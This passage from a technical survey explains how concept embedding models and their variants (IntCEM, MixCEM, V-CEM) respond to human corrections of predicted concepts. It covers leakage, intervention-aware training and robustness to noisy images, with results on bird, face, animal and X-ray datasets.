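The table shows accuracy before any correction, averaged over five training runs. It includes a small synthetic task, XOR, in which the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is true. All the models used a linear label predictor, and the CEMs were trained with RandInt.

| Model | Birds | Faces | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concept labels | 73.4% | 26.8% | 99.3% |
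| Concepts rounded to 0 or 1 | 67.1% | 24.2% | 51.3% |
| Concept probabilities | 73.0% | 25.1% | 51.4% |
| Hybrid bottleneck | 70.7% | 30.2% | 99.2% |
| CEM | 77.1% | 30.6% | 99.2% |

The models predicted the concepts about equally well, so better concept predictions don't explain these differences. The hybrid's average on the birds is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 64.3% to 77.7%.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues then corrected randomly chosen concepts, using the same choices for all models with the same random seed. CEMs improved strongly on both tasks. On the faces, they started ahead of the models with one number per concept and were also ahead when a large share of the concepts were corrected. This makes sense if the CEMs' embeddings also carried traces of the two unlabelled attributes.

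The CEM's advantage on the birds depends on which model it is compared with. In the table's models, the encoder and label predictor were trained together. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained the label predictor of a one-number model separately, on true concept values, it tended to respond better to correct interventions than the CEM did. On the faces, this kind of model improved only mildly and fell well behind the CEM. The separately trained model is the simpler choice when the concepts determine the answer and users rarely make mistakes.

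Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, also found that CEMs gained less from correct interventions than an ordinary bottleneck model. This held on three datasets, of birds, faces and animals, although each curve came from a single training run.

### Why hybrid bottlenecks can ignore corrections

The hybrid in the bird experiment had 1,792 numbers, as many as the CEM, but only 112 were concept scores and the other 1,680 had no labels. Correcting concepts had little effect on the hybrid's accuracy, whether the scores were probabilities or logits.

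This is probably because the label predictor can identify the species from the unlabelled numbers alone. Ordinary training doesn't tie those numbers to particular concepts or make the predictor rely on the concept scores. Correcting "black wing" changes one number and leaves all the other evidence for the old answer in place. In a CEM, the same correction replaces 16 numbers, all shaped partly by the concept loss. Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that a side channel around the concepts might also carry information about the concept a user is trying to change.

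Later work shows that hybrids can avoid this failure. Espinosa Zarlenga found that hybrids with only a few extra numbers respond to corrections even when the concept set is incomplete. A hybrid with 22 bird concepts and 500 extra numbers did not respond to corrections after ordinary training, but became highly responsive when training also penalised the wrong answers it gave with every concept corrected. Before any corrections, the hybrid trained with this penalty identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a model with only the 22 concept scores.

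Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each label predictor gave to each species. The hybrid retrained with the extra training term shared an average of 4.3 with the model that had only concept scores, while the hybrid without that term shared 2.0. Two models with only concept scores, trained from different random seeds, shared 4.5. The 2022 result therefore reflects how Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained the hybrids, as well as the presence of a side channel.

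### What a wrong embedding still carries

Users make mistakes too, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also set concepts to the wrong values on purpose. Models with one number per concept quickly lost accuracy. CEMs lost little accuracy after a few errors but more as errors accumulated, while the accuracy of hybrids barely changed. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that a CEM's "wrong" embedding still carries information about the answer, but they left testing this to future work.

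Their XOR result shows that the embeddings must carry more than their own concept's value. If each embedding depended only on its own concept, the linear layer's score would be a sum u + v, with u set by the first concept and v by the second. To get every case right, the score would have to be positive for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and negative for (0, 0) and (1, 1). But the first two scores add up to u₀ + u₁ + v₀ + v₁, and so do the last two, so the first two can't both be positive while the last two are both negative. At least one of the four cases would be wrong, so a CEM that gets 99% right must have put information about one concept into the other's embedding.

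The bird embeddings also contained extra information. In a plot of the vectors for "has white wings", birds with and without white wings formed two separate clusters, and within each cluster birds of the same species lay close together. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained a CEM on 28 of the 112 concepts and used linear probes on its bottleneck to predict the other 84. The probes were right 94.3% of the time, compared with 91.8% for probes on a hybrid model. The researchers treat this as a sign that the representation is interpretable, but it also shows that the vectors for the 28 concepts contain a lot of information about concepts they aren't meant to represent.

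This is leakage, and it can protect a user from a mistaken intervention. If someone marks a white wing as black, the c⁺ that replaces the old vector still comes from a photograph of a white-winged bird, and its traces of the species can keep the answer correct. The same traces can also make a correct intervention less effective, because they may still favor the model's earlier answer.

Leakage is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know why the model gave its answer. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts records. If the model's tumour-grade representation also encodes clues about spread, then when a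 doctor changes the grade, the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the grade. Parisini and colleagues conclude that CEMs favour accuracy over interpretability.

Huang and colleagues found some evidence of such hidden dependence when they removed the backgrounds from animal photographs. Concept accuracy fell by about three percentage points in both the CEM and an ordinary bottleneck model. Species accuracy fell from 77% to 37% in the CEM and from 75% to 45% in the ordinary model. The CEM's species predictions apparently depended more than the ordinary model's did on background information that the concept predictions did not show. This result, too, came from a single run per model.

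*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that the kind of leakage matters. It accepts that extra information about the answer can be useful if it is well controlled and the concepts are incomplete, but it considers information about one concept leaking into another always undesirable. The XOR embeddings fail that standard even though they give the right answer.

Espinosa Zarlenga proposes two conditions under which leakage is "benign". Both conditions use conditional mutual information, I(A; B | D), which measures how much information B adds about A when D is already known. In the conditions, Y is the answer, X is the input, C is the true concepts, and R is the leaked part of the representation.

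- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The leaked part contains everything in the input that helps predict the answer and that the concepts leave out.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). Here C̄ᵢ is the part of concept i's representation that a correction changes, Rᵢ is the leaked part, and Ĉ₋ᵢ stands for the representations of the other concepts. The changeable part should add as much about the answer as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

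Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that a representation that meets these conditions doesn't guarantee useful corrections, because the outcome also depends on the label predictor. Verghese and colleagues proved by construction that correcting a concept can raise the expected error by an arbitrarily large amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

A true correction can make the label prediction worse. Suppose that the encoder predicts the opposite wing colour in overexposed photographs, and that the leaked part records the overexposure. The label predictor can learn to reverse the colour in those photographs and so get the right label. If a birder enters the true colour, the label predictor reverses that too and ends up using the wrong colour.

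Whether leakage is acceptable therefore depends on what the correction is for. If the goal is only to get better answers from an incomplete set of concepts, it is enough to measure whether corrections improve accuracy on new photographs, both when a few concepts are corrected and when all of them are. That measurement can't establish what the answer would have been if the bird had a brown wing, because the replacement embedding still comes from a photograph of the original bird. Deliberately wrong corrections provide a further test. If they hardly change the answers, the model is probably getting much of its information from somewhere other than the concept values. A later section covers the related problem of leakage poisoning, in which noise in the photograph survives a correction.

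## Training a model on interventions before it meets them

A label predictor trained only on the model's own concept predictions isn't trained to predict labels from corrected bottleneck vectors. The methods in this section correct concepts during training, when their true values are available, so that the predictor also learns from corrected vectors.

### Random corrections

The simplest method is RandInt, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced together with CEMs. For each photograph and each concept, RandInt decides at random whether to replace the predicted probability p with the true value t, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The concept's vector in the bottleneck is then

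- t · c⁺ + (1 − t) · c⁻ with probability p_int, or
- p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻ with probability 1 − p_int.

The first line gives the same vector as a user's correction. RandInt makes the choice independently for each concept, with p_int set to 0.25. At test time, the model uses its own predictions for any concepts nobody intervenes on.

RandInt changes which embedding the task loss trains. Suppose a concept is present but the model assigns it probability p = 0.1, and let G be the gradient of the task loss with respect to the mixed vector. Through the ordinary mixture, c⁺ receives 0.1 G and c⁻ receives 0.9 G, so the task loss mostly trains the embedding for "absent" even though the concept is present. Both embeddings also receive some gradient through p, which the model computes from them.

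When RandInt replaces p with 1, the mixed vector is c⁺. All of G then goes to c⁺ and none to c⁻, and no gradient passes through p because 1 is a constant. The concept loss still trains both embeddings, and the task loss can still change c⁻ indirectly through the network that computes h. With p_int = 0.25, the average weight of c⁺ in this example rises from 0.1 to 0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.1 = 0.325. The label predictor therefore gets more training with c⁺ on photographs in which the model misses the concept, which addresses the weakness described in the previous section.

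On the bird dataset, raising p_int slightly lowered accuracy before any correction but made corrections much more effective. This benefit levelled off at a p_int of around 0.25. CEMs trained with RandInt gained significantly more from corrections than CEMs trained without it. RandInt adds almost no training time, but the gain depends on the architecture and is smaller for MixCEM, a later model described in the next section.

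RandInt rarely produces a fully corrected state. With 112 concepts, it corrects 28 on average and nearly always between 14 and 42. With the six concepts of the face task, it corrects all six in about one of every 4,096 cases. The label predictor's accuracy after a full correction therefore depends largely on what it learned from partly corrected states. However, when the model predicts a photograph's concepts confidently and correctly, the resulting state is close to a fully corrected one.

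### Why random corrections can hurt a single-number bottleneck

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also applied RandInt to models that store each concept as one number. With RandInt, these models performed slightly better under corrections on the birds, where the concepts are treated as complete, but worse on the faces, where the six concepts leave out some of the information needed for the answer.

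In these models, a correction replaces the predicted probability with a 0 or 1 that is the same for every photograph. The encoder's weights do not affect that constant, so the task loss cannot train the encoder to make the corrected value more useful and can only adapt the label predictor to it.

Training on interventions works when the concepts determine the answer. As p_int approaches 1, the predictor trains on true concept values, like the separately trained predictors of Koh and colleagues, which tend to respond well to corrections.

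When the concept set is incomplete, the predicted numbers can also carry clues about what it leaves out, and correcting a concept erases those clues. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that RandInt then acts like dropout, a training method that switches off random units so that a network doesn't rely too much on any of them. The predictor learns to depend less on each concept, so it responds less when a user corrects one. In a CEM, the replacement embedding still comes from the photograph, so it can keep such clues, and the task loss can keep improving it. The results on birds and faces fit this explanation but do not test it directly.

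### Learning which concept to ask about

In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) criticise RandInt on two grounds. It penalises a wrong answer by the same amount no matter how many concepts have been corrected, so training doesn't push the model to do better when it gets more help. It also treats all concepts as equally likely to be corrected, although users may start with the ones that matter most.

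Their intervention-aware concept embedding model (IntCEM) keeps the CEM architecture and adds a small network called a policy. The policy reads the current bottleneck and a list of the concepts already corrected, and gives each concept a probability of being the next one to correct. At test time, it can suggest which concept a user should check. Each training step works as follows:

1. Correct a random starting set of concepts, choosing each with probability 0.25. Mutually exclusive concepts, such as the wing colours, are corrected together.
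2. Draw the number of further corrections, n, at random between 1 and a maximum that grows from 2 to 6 during training.
3. Sample a concept from the policy's probabilities, set it to its true value and recompute the bottleneck. Do this n times.
4. Compute the model's answer from the starting state and again from the final state.

The sequence of corrections in step 3 is called a trajectory. Training minimises

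L = L_pred + λ_roll · L_roll + λ_concept · L_concept,

where the two λs set the balance between the terms:

- **L_pred** penalises wrong answers. It equals (ℓ₀ + γⁿ ℓₙ) / (1 + γⁿ), where ℓ₀ is the loss on the answer at the start of the trajectory and ℓₙ the loss at the end. With γ = 1.1, the final answer counts 1.77 times as much as the first after six corrections.
- **L_roll** trains the policy to imitate an oracle called Skyline. At each step, Skyline picks the concept whose correction would give the right answer the highest probability. L_roll is the average of −log π, where π is the probability that the policy gave to Skyline's choice. Skyline needs to know the right answer, so it can guide the policy only in training.
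- **L_concept** penalises wrong concept probabilities, as in a CEM.

Choosing one concept from a list is a discrete step, which would normally block gradients, so IntCEM uses Gumbel-Softmax, a standard differentiable approximation. This lets the policy also learn from L_pred, which is lower when the policy's choices lead to better answers.

### What IntCEM gains and what it costs

The table compares IntCEM with a CEM trained with RandInt. It shows accuracy after correcting a given share of the concepts in random order, averaged over five training runs. Mutually exclusive concepts count as one group.

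| Task | Model | None corrected | 25% | 50% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 concepts | CEM | 79.0% | 84.1% | 89.7% | 96.8% |
| Birds, 112 concepts | IntCEM | 78.0% | 88.5% | 96.1% | 99.9% |
| Birds, 22 concepts | CEM | 75.5% | 77.8% | 82.3% | 91.5% |
| Birds, 22 concepts | IntCEM | 74.7% | 78.3% | 85.9% | 96.5% |
| Faces, 6 concepts | CEM | 31.0% | 33.3% | 38.8% | 48.1% |
| Faces, 6 concepts | IntCEM | 38.1% | 42.3% | 52.0% | 70.0% |

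On the bird data, IntCEM starts about one percentage point behind the CEM and is ahead once a quarter of the concepts have been corrected. The final accuracy of 99.9% is less impressive given the species-wide labels described in the first section, because a full set of true values carries a lot of information about the species.

On the face images, the six labelled attributes alone cannot explain IntCEM's 70.0%. A model with one number per concept, and a label predictor trained separately on true concept values, reached only 29.4% with all six corrected. IntCEM's embeddings must therefore carry information about the two unlabelled attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured how much information each concept's representation contained about other concepts, and found more of this leakage in IntCEM than in the CEM on four of five tasks. They suggest the leakage may be healthy because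 it can still help after a correction. It also makes IntCEM, like CEMs, a poor tool for what-if questions.

The learned policy explains little of the gain on the birds. An IntCEM trained on randomly chosen trajectories scored 88.5% with a quarter of the concepts corrected and 95.9% with half corrected, almost the same as the full version. On the faces it scored only 33.5% and 40.7%, so the policy mattered much more. Part of the policy's effect there seems to come from L_roll changing the embeddings, since accuracy before any correction rose from 30.7% with λ_roll = 0.1 to 38.1% with λ_roll = 5.

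A good policy helps a user decide which concepts to check. On the birds with all 112 concepts, following the learned policy for a quarter of the corrections gave 94.1% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for a random order. Training a policy to imitate Skyline after the IntCEM was finished gave only 88.4%. Checking the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5, which needs no training, reached 93.4%. This rule did better than the learned policy on the faces, 50.8% to 47.6%, so it is worth trying before training a policy.

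Training an IntCEM on the birds took about twice as long as training a CEM. Each pass through the data took 65 seconds instead of 41, and training needed 224 passes on average instead of 174, though the number varied a lot between runs.

A second drawback is that IntCEM is sensitive to wrong corrections, which are absent from its training. A few deliberately wrong corrections sharply reduced its accuracy, especially when the learned policy selected which concepts to set incorrectly. CEMs tolerated a few errors better. This sensitivity suggests that IntCEM's answers depend on the concept values a user enters, but it makes the model risky where users often make mistakes.

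The same losses work less well when a model represents each concept with a single number. Models that stored this number as a probability did not improve, while those that stored it as a logit became more accurate after many corrections but varied widely between runs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues again attribute this partly to gradients, which cannot pass through a number that a correction has fixed.

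### Fine-tuning a network that is already trained

RandInt and IntCEM need a model with a bottleneck and concept labels for its training data. Laguna and colleagues instead adapted an ordinary pretrained network, using a smaller labelled set. They edited its activations with the probe method from the first section, which replaces an activation z with a nearby z′ from which the probe q predicts the desired concept values c′.

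They define a network's intervenability as the average amount by which such edits reduce the loss:

E[L(f(z), y) − L(f(z′), y)].

Here y is the right answer and f is the part of the network after the edit. Training could increase this difference simply by making the unedited answers worse. Laguna and colleagues therefore minimise a weighted sum of the two losses:

(1 − β) · L(f(z), y) + β · L(f(z′), y).

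This is a bilevel problem, because z′ is itself the solution of the probe method's minimisation, so minimising the loss over the network's weights requires solving another minimisation for each input. The experiments used β = 1, which leaves only the loss after the edit, and trained only f. For each batch of inputs, the procedure has three steps:

1. Compute z and choose the concept values c′ to enter.
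2. Starting from z, adjust z′ by gradient descent until it almost stops changing.
3. Run f on z′ and update the weights of f to reduce the loss.

Training the earlier layers as well would change z, so the probe might no longer predict the concepts correctly. Ideally, the probe would be retrained as z changes, which would add a third minimisation inside the other two. With the earlier layers and the probe fixed, z′ does not depend on the weights of f, so the outer problem becomes ordinary training on edited activations. Fixing the earlier layers also keeps their activations usable for other tasks.

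Fine-tuning therefore adapts f to the edits without bringing them closer to natural activations. The same input and concept values still give the same z′. RandInt is an exception because it also trains the encoder that produces the replacement embeddings.

Because f was fine-tuned on only one kind of edit, a different probe, a stronger edit or another way of choosing concepts may still produce states that it handles badly. Fine-tuning also produces a different network. This may not matter to a doctor who wants useful corrections, but a researcher cannot use the fine-tuned network's response as evidence of how the original one used a concept.

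### Results on synthetic data, animals and X-rays

Laguna and colleagues first used synthetic data with 30 concepts. When the answer depended only on the concepts, the fine-tuned networks responded to corrections about as well as concept bottleneck models. Corrections still helped when the labelled set was cut to 0.5% of its original size, or about 50 examples.

In a second version, the answer also depended on information outside the concepts. The ordinary networks were then more accurate than the bottleneck models, and they remained so after fine-tuning, which also made corrections more effective. Laguna and colleagues also turned the already trained network into a bottleneck model by training a new label predictor on the probe's concept predictions, but corrections made that model worse.

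Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) contains 37,322 animal photographs labelled with 85 attributes. Corrections helped even the original networks, and after fine-tuning, they outperformed bottleneck models. This is an easy test, because all animals of a species share the same attributes. Before any correction, the original networks already had an AUROC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) of 0.996.

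On the harder chest X-ray data, corrections improved the networks only after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned networks then outperformed the bottleneck models. With other methods that used the same labelled images, corrections were only slightly helpful, useless or harmful, so the extra labels alone do not explain the improvement. Even without corrections, fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.789 to 0.808, compared with 0.765 for the bottleneck model.

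However, the X-ray task favours corrections because the true concept values reveal much of the answer. The networks had to predict whether the radiologist's report recorded any finding, and the concepts were 13 more specific labels from the same report.

The experiment also leaves open why corrections failed before fine-tuning. The original networks may not have relied on the labelled findings, as Laguna and colleagues suspect, or the later layers may have responded badly to unfamiliar activations. Fine-tuning could fix either problem, because it trains f both to use the concept information in z′ and to handle edited activations.

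### Preventing harm from partial corrections

A training method also has to choose which corrected states to include. With 50 concepts, users can correct any of 2⁵⁰ subsets, about a quadrillion. One option is to add a loss for wrong answers when every concept is correct, as in the hybrid models of the previous section, but this covers only the full set, and users will often stop much earlier.

Verghese and colleagues found that training on fully corrected states did not reliably prevent harm from partial corrections. On the bird data, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198 after ordinary training. With an extra training loss for fully corrected states, it lowered the average loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the correction orders still passed through a state that was worse than no correction.

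IntCEM does train on partly corrected states, but L_pred looks only at the answers at the two ends of a trajectory. It does not directly penalise a correction that makes the answer worse. Verghese and colleagues add a loss that does:

L_mono = E[max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S))].

Here ℓ(S) is the loss on one example after correcting the concepts in the set S, and i is one more concept to correct. If the extra correction raises the loss from 0.50 to 0.56, the penalty is 0.06. If the loss falls or stays the same, the penalty is zero. If no correction ever raised the average loss, regardless of which concepts had already been corrected, then no sequence of corrections could leave the average loss higher than at the start.

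Training cannot feasibly check every possible correction, so it samples five per batch. It first draws the size of S uniformly from 0 to 49, then picks the concepts at random. Training therefore covers early and late corrections equally, whereas under RandInt the number of corrected concepts stays close to a quarter of the total.

A model could avoid this penalty by ignoring the concept scores, so that corrections never changed its answer. Verghese and colleagues therefore kept the loss for fully corrected states, which rewards the model for using the true values. In their synthetic experiments, L_mono alone was less effective than that loss at preventing harm after a full correction.

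The model could also lower L_mono by making its concept predictions worse, so that replacing one with its true value looked like an improvement. To prevent this, Verghese and colleagues stopped the gradients of L_mono from reaching the concept predictions, so only the label predictor and the hybrid's unlabelled numbers could adapt to L_mono. Without this step, concept errors rose significantly in the synthetic experiments.

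On the bird data, adding L_mono cut the worst rise in loss along a correction order by 92.6% on average, from 0.0054 to 0.0004. After this change, 51.4% of orders still counted as harmful, but that figure overstates the problem because an order counted as harmful if the average loss rose by more than 0.00000001 at any intermediate point.

Accuracy before corrections was nearly the same with ordinary training (77.9%), the loss for fully corrected states (78.2%) and both losses (78.1%). Concept predictions were slightly worse than with ordinary training, with a mean squared error of 0.146 instead of 0.141.

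The synthetic experiments gave similar results. Without either loss, 84% of the correction orders were harmful, and harmful orders became more common as unlabelled concepts contributed more to the answer. Adding L_mono to the loss for fully corrected states reduced the worst partial harm by up to 99.7%.

Verghese and colleagues sampled corrections at random in both training and testing, while a user or a learned policy would choose them in a more systematic order. Some random combinations may also be implausible, which would mean that part of the training covers states that would rarely occur in use. The bird models used fixed features from a pretrained image encoder. The same loss has yet to be tested on CEMs.

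## Keeping corrections effective when the input is unusual

The training methods in the previous section prepare a model for corrected states, but those states come from ordinary photographs. When someone corrects the concepts of a noisy photograph, the rest of the bottleneck can still reflect the noise even if every value they enter is right. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this problem leakage poisoning.

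### How noise survives a correction

In a CEM, a correction changes only the weight that mixes a concept's two embeddings. Even after a user corrects all 112 bird concepts, all 1,792 numbers in the bottleneck are still computed from the image, and noise can make them differ from the values the label predictor trained on.

In a bottleneck with one probability per concept, no information from the image is left once the user has corrected every concept, so the model must give the same answer for a clean and a noisy photograph of the same bird.

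Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this by setting as many as 10% of the colour values in each test photograph to their minimum or maximum. The table shows accuracy on the bird dataset with 112 concepts. The second model is a post-hoc bottleneck, which computes concept scores from the activation of an already trained network. Its side channel adds a prediction made directly from that activation.

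| Concepts corrected | One number, clean | One number, noisy | Side channel, clean | Side channel, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 14.4% | 71.8% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 38.3% | 76.3% | 9.8% |
| 40% | 90.4% | 77.6% | 80.6% | 18.7% |
| 60% | 95.4% | 91.9% | 83.4% | 28.6% |
| 80% | 97.3% | 96.6% | 86.3% | 40.6% |
| All | 98.0% | 98.0% | 88.1% | 50.3% |

The one-number model recovers fully only after many corrections, because the uncorrected concepts are still affected by the noise. The side-channel model never recovers. Without the side channel, the same kind of post-hoc model reached about 84% accuracy on both clean and noisy photographs once every concept was correct. The side channel raised accuracy by about four points on clean photographs and lowered it by more than thirty on noisy ones, although results varied by several points between training runs.

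CEMs have the same weakness. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, a fully corrected CEM scored 90.6% on clean images and 75.3% on noisy ones. A fully corrected one-number model scored 89.3% on both.

### What a correction should guarantee

Removing all information that comes from the image would prevent leakage poisoning, but a model with an incomplete concept set needs some of it. With the 22-concept bird set, a one-number model identified 56.5% of clean photographs before any correction, while a CEM identified 74.4%. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude from their experiments, without proving it, that there is a trade-off. Some image information has to remain after a correction to make up for missing concepts, but the same information can mislead the label predictor when the image is noisy.

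They also propose a minimum standard, bounded intervenability. Let S be the set of concepts that the user has corrected, c_S their true values, and A(x, S, c_S) the probability that the corrected model gives to the right answer y. The standard requires

E_test[A(x, S, c_S)] ≥ E_ordinary[P(y | c_S)]

for every choice of S and every test distribution. The right-hand side is what an ideal classifier would achieve on ordinary data if it knew only the corrected values. With no corrections and 200 equally common species, that is 0.5%. With all 112 bird concepts it is close to 100%, because the cleaned-up labels are the same for every bird of a species. A model that falls below the bound would do better to ignore the image and use only what the user entered.

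No model can literally meet this standard for every test distribution, since someone could build a test set entirely from birds whose concepts point to the wrong species. The standard makes sense for changes such as noise or blur, which don't change the concepts or the answer.

The bound is also hard to compute because there are far too many sets S to train a classifier for each. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead used one small network for every S, trained on true concept values with each value blanked with probability 0.25. With 112 concepts, an average of 28 are blank in each training example. When a user has corrected only ten, 102 are blank, so the network has to estimate the bound from inputs unlike those it was trained on. Its estimate is probably too low when few concepts have been corrected, which makes the standard easier to pass.

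### MixCEM: letting the model turn down the image

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model (MixCEM) to use information from the image when the image looks ordinary and to rely on fixed embeddings when it does not. For each concept, it works as follows:

1. Training learns two global embeddings, e⁺ for "present" and e⁻ for "absent", which are the same for every image.
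2. Two linear layers compute residuals r⁺(x) and r⁻(x) from the image. These can carry information that the concept labels leave out.
3. A scoring function reads e⁺ + r⁺(x) and e⁻ + r⁻(x) and predicts the probability p that the concept is present.
4. The model scales the residuals by its certainty: c⁺ = e⁺ + (1 − H(p)) · r⁺(x), and likewise for c⁻.
5. It mixes c⁺ and c⁻ in proportion to p, as a CEM does, and a linear layer predicts the answer from all the mixed vectors.

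H(p) is the entropy of the prediction, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The factor 1 − H(p) gates the residual according to how certain the concept prediction is. It lets 92% of the residual through when p = 0.99 and 53% when p = 0.9, where H is 0.47. At p = 0.5 it blocks the residual entirely. The gate is based on the idea that concept predictions tend to be less certain on noisy images, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues observed in a CEM on the bird photographs.

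To correct a concept, the user sets p to 1 or 0. It matters whether the gate sees this new value. Suppose e⁺ = (1.0, 0.0), r⁺ = (0.4, −0.6) and the model predicted p = 0.1 for a concept that is present. If the gate keeps the model's prediction, the corrected vector is

(1.0, 0.0) + 0.53 · (0.4, −0.6) = (1.21, −0.32).

If the gate used the corrected value instead, H would be zero and the whole residual would pass, giving (1.4, −0.6). Every correction would then open the gate fully and remove the design's protection. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues write that the correction replaces p in the computation of the mixed vector, which implies that the gate keeps the original prediction, and anyone implementing the method should make sure that it does.

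The gate measures uncertainty about a concept, which is only a rough sign that an image is unusual. A clean photograph with the wing half hidden can also close the gate. A confident but wrong prediction on a noisy photograph is more dangerous, because the gate stays mostly open. If the model predicts p = 0.01 for a concept that is present, 92% of a noisy residual stays in the vector after the user's correction.

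Calibration reduces this risk. After training, MixCEM freezes the model and fits two parameters, a and b, on held-out data. It then computes each concept's probability as σ(az + b), where z is the concept's logit and σ is the sigmoid function. If the model is overconfident, a is below 1. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, a prediction of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and the gate falls from 0.92 to 0.56. But the held-out images are ordinary, so calibration doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities on noisy ones.

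Training minimises three losses:

L_task(y, f(ĉ)) + λ_c · L_concept + λ_p · L_task(y, f(ē)).

The first two terms are the same as in a CEM, with ĉ as the full bottleneck. The third term, the prior-error loss, uses ē, a bottleneck made only of the global embeddings selected by the true concept values. The label predictor therefore also trains on the exact fallback state it would receive if a user corrected every concept and every gate was closed.

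MixCEM adds randomness to training by using RandInt and by setting residuals to zero with probability p_drop, so that the label predictor learns to work without some of them. At test time it draws 50 bottlenecks with different residuals missing and averages their predictions. On the bird data, this averaging made predictions only about 4% slower than a CEM's.

### Results on noisy images

On clean photographs, MixCEM's accuracy before corrections was within two percentage points of the best concept-based model's on most tasks, and it matched the CEM's on both versions of the bird data.

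With only 22 bird concepts and noise in 5% of the colour values, MixCEM identified 29.69% of the birds without correction, compared with 24.08% for the CEM. Both models reached 74–75% on clean photographs, so MixCEM does not make uncorrected predictions robust to noise. Its lead over the CEM disappeared once noise affected more than about 10% of the values.

The larger gains came after corrections. In the AwA2 task, which uses animal photographs, nine of the 85 concepts were labelled. Correcting all nine raised MixCEM's accuracy on noisy images from 16.7% to 83.7%. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report improvements of up to about 48% over the CEM and 41% over IntCEM on this task. MixCEM also exceeded the estimated bound on these images, so its residuals probably still supplied useful information despite the noise. With the same corrections, it reached 98.0% on clean images, so the noise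 lowered its accuracy by about 14 points.

MixCEM stayed near or above the estimated bound on every task except CIFAR-10 and, for a short stretch, the face task. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the concept labels. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, produced the CIFAR-10 labels, and people judged the face attributes subjectively. Another possible explanation for CIFAR-10 is that λ_p was 0.1 instead of the 1 used elsewhere. In tests on a smaller version of the bird task, low values of λ_p made corrections less effective on both clean and noisy images.

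Other changes to the images gave a similar picture:

- **Low resolution.** On images reduced to 25% of their size, a fully corrected MixCEM was up to about 20 percentage points ahead of the CEM and IntCEM.
- **New kinds of digit.** Models learned to judge whether eleven handwritten digits added up to more than a threshold, with only five digits labelled as concepts. The test used photographs of house numbers instead. With all five concepts corrected, MixCEM's AUROC was about 31 points above the CEM's, 7 above IntCEM's and 3 above that of ProbCBM, a model with fixed embeddings.
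- **Shuffled backgrounds.** When each species lost the background it had in training and the concept set was incomplete, a fully corrected MixCEM beat IntCEM by more than ten points. With all 112 concepts labelled, one-number models and ProbCBM did better than MixCEM before any correction.

It is less clear which part of MixCEM produces these gains. Corrections on the birds worked almost as well without residual dropout, though dropout helped on the faces. Calibration helped on the harder bird and animal tasks but hurt on the faces. RandInt helped less than it does in a CEM, and corrections still worked well without the concept loss. These results suggest that the prior-error loss is the most important part. The reported ablations do not remove the gate, so its contribution is unknown.

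Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues name two situations in which MixCEM may fail. If the noise makes a concept unrecognisable to the user too, the user cannot correct it, and its residual may continue to cause errors in the label prediction. When the concept set is incomplete, corrections do not always restore the accuracy seen on clean images.

### Fixed embeddings for corrected concepts

A simpler solution is to discard the image's contribution whenever a user corrects a concept. Probabilistic concept bottleneck models (ProbCBMs) represent each concept as a probability distribution over vectors, computed from the image. A correction replaces the concept's vector with a learned mean for "present" or "absent", which is the same for every image.

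With all six face attributes corrected, a ProbCBM scored 63.0% on both clean and noisy photographs. MixCEM scored 69.2% on clean photographs but 62.5% on noisy ones, so its residuals helped only when the image was clean.

This comparison also weakens one argument for MixCEM. MixCEM exceeded the estimated bound on noisy faces, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues take this as a sign that it was still using helpful information from the image. But a fully corrected ProbCBM, which has only the six true values to work with, scored slightly higher. The true bound must therefore be at least about 63%, and MixCEM did not exceed it. The argument still holds for the animals.

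Fixed embeddings reduce accuracy when the concept set is incomplete. On clean photographs without corrections, the ProbCBM identified 60.6% of the birds using 22 concepts, while MixCEM identified 74.5%. Using nine concepts, they identified 67.1% and 88.7% of the animals, respectively.

De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) designed *V-CEM*, a variational concept embedding model, to keep a CEM's accuracy while making its corrections independent of the image. The model computes embeddings from the image, but training pulls them toward two learned centres, μ⁺ for "present" and μ⁻ for "absent". A correction replaces the embedding with the matching centre.

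The pull comes from a penalty on the difference between two distributions. One is a normal distribution around the embedding that the model computes from the image, with mean μ̂ and variances σ²_z. The other is a normal distribution with variance 1 around the right centre μ. For an embedding of m numbers, the penalty is

½ · [‖μ̂ − μ‖² + Σ_z (σ²_z − 1 − log σ²_z)].

If all the variances are 1, it is half the squared distance to the centre. A weight λ_p, which is different from MixCEM's λ_p, sets its strength. When λ_p is 0, the model behaves like a CEM, and as λ_p grows, it behaves increasingly like a one-number bottleneck. De Santis and colleagues used 0.05.

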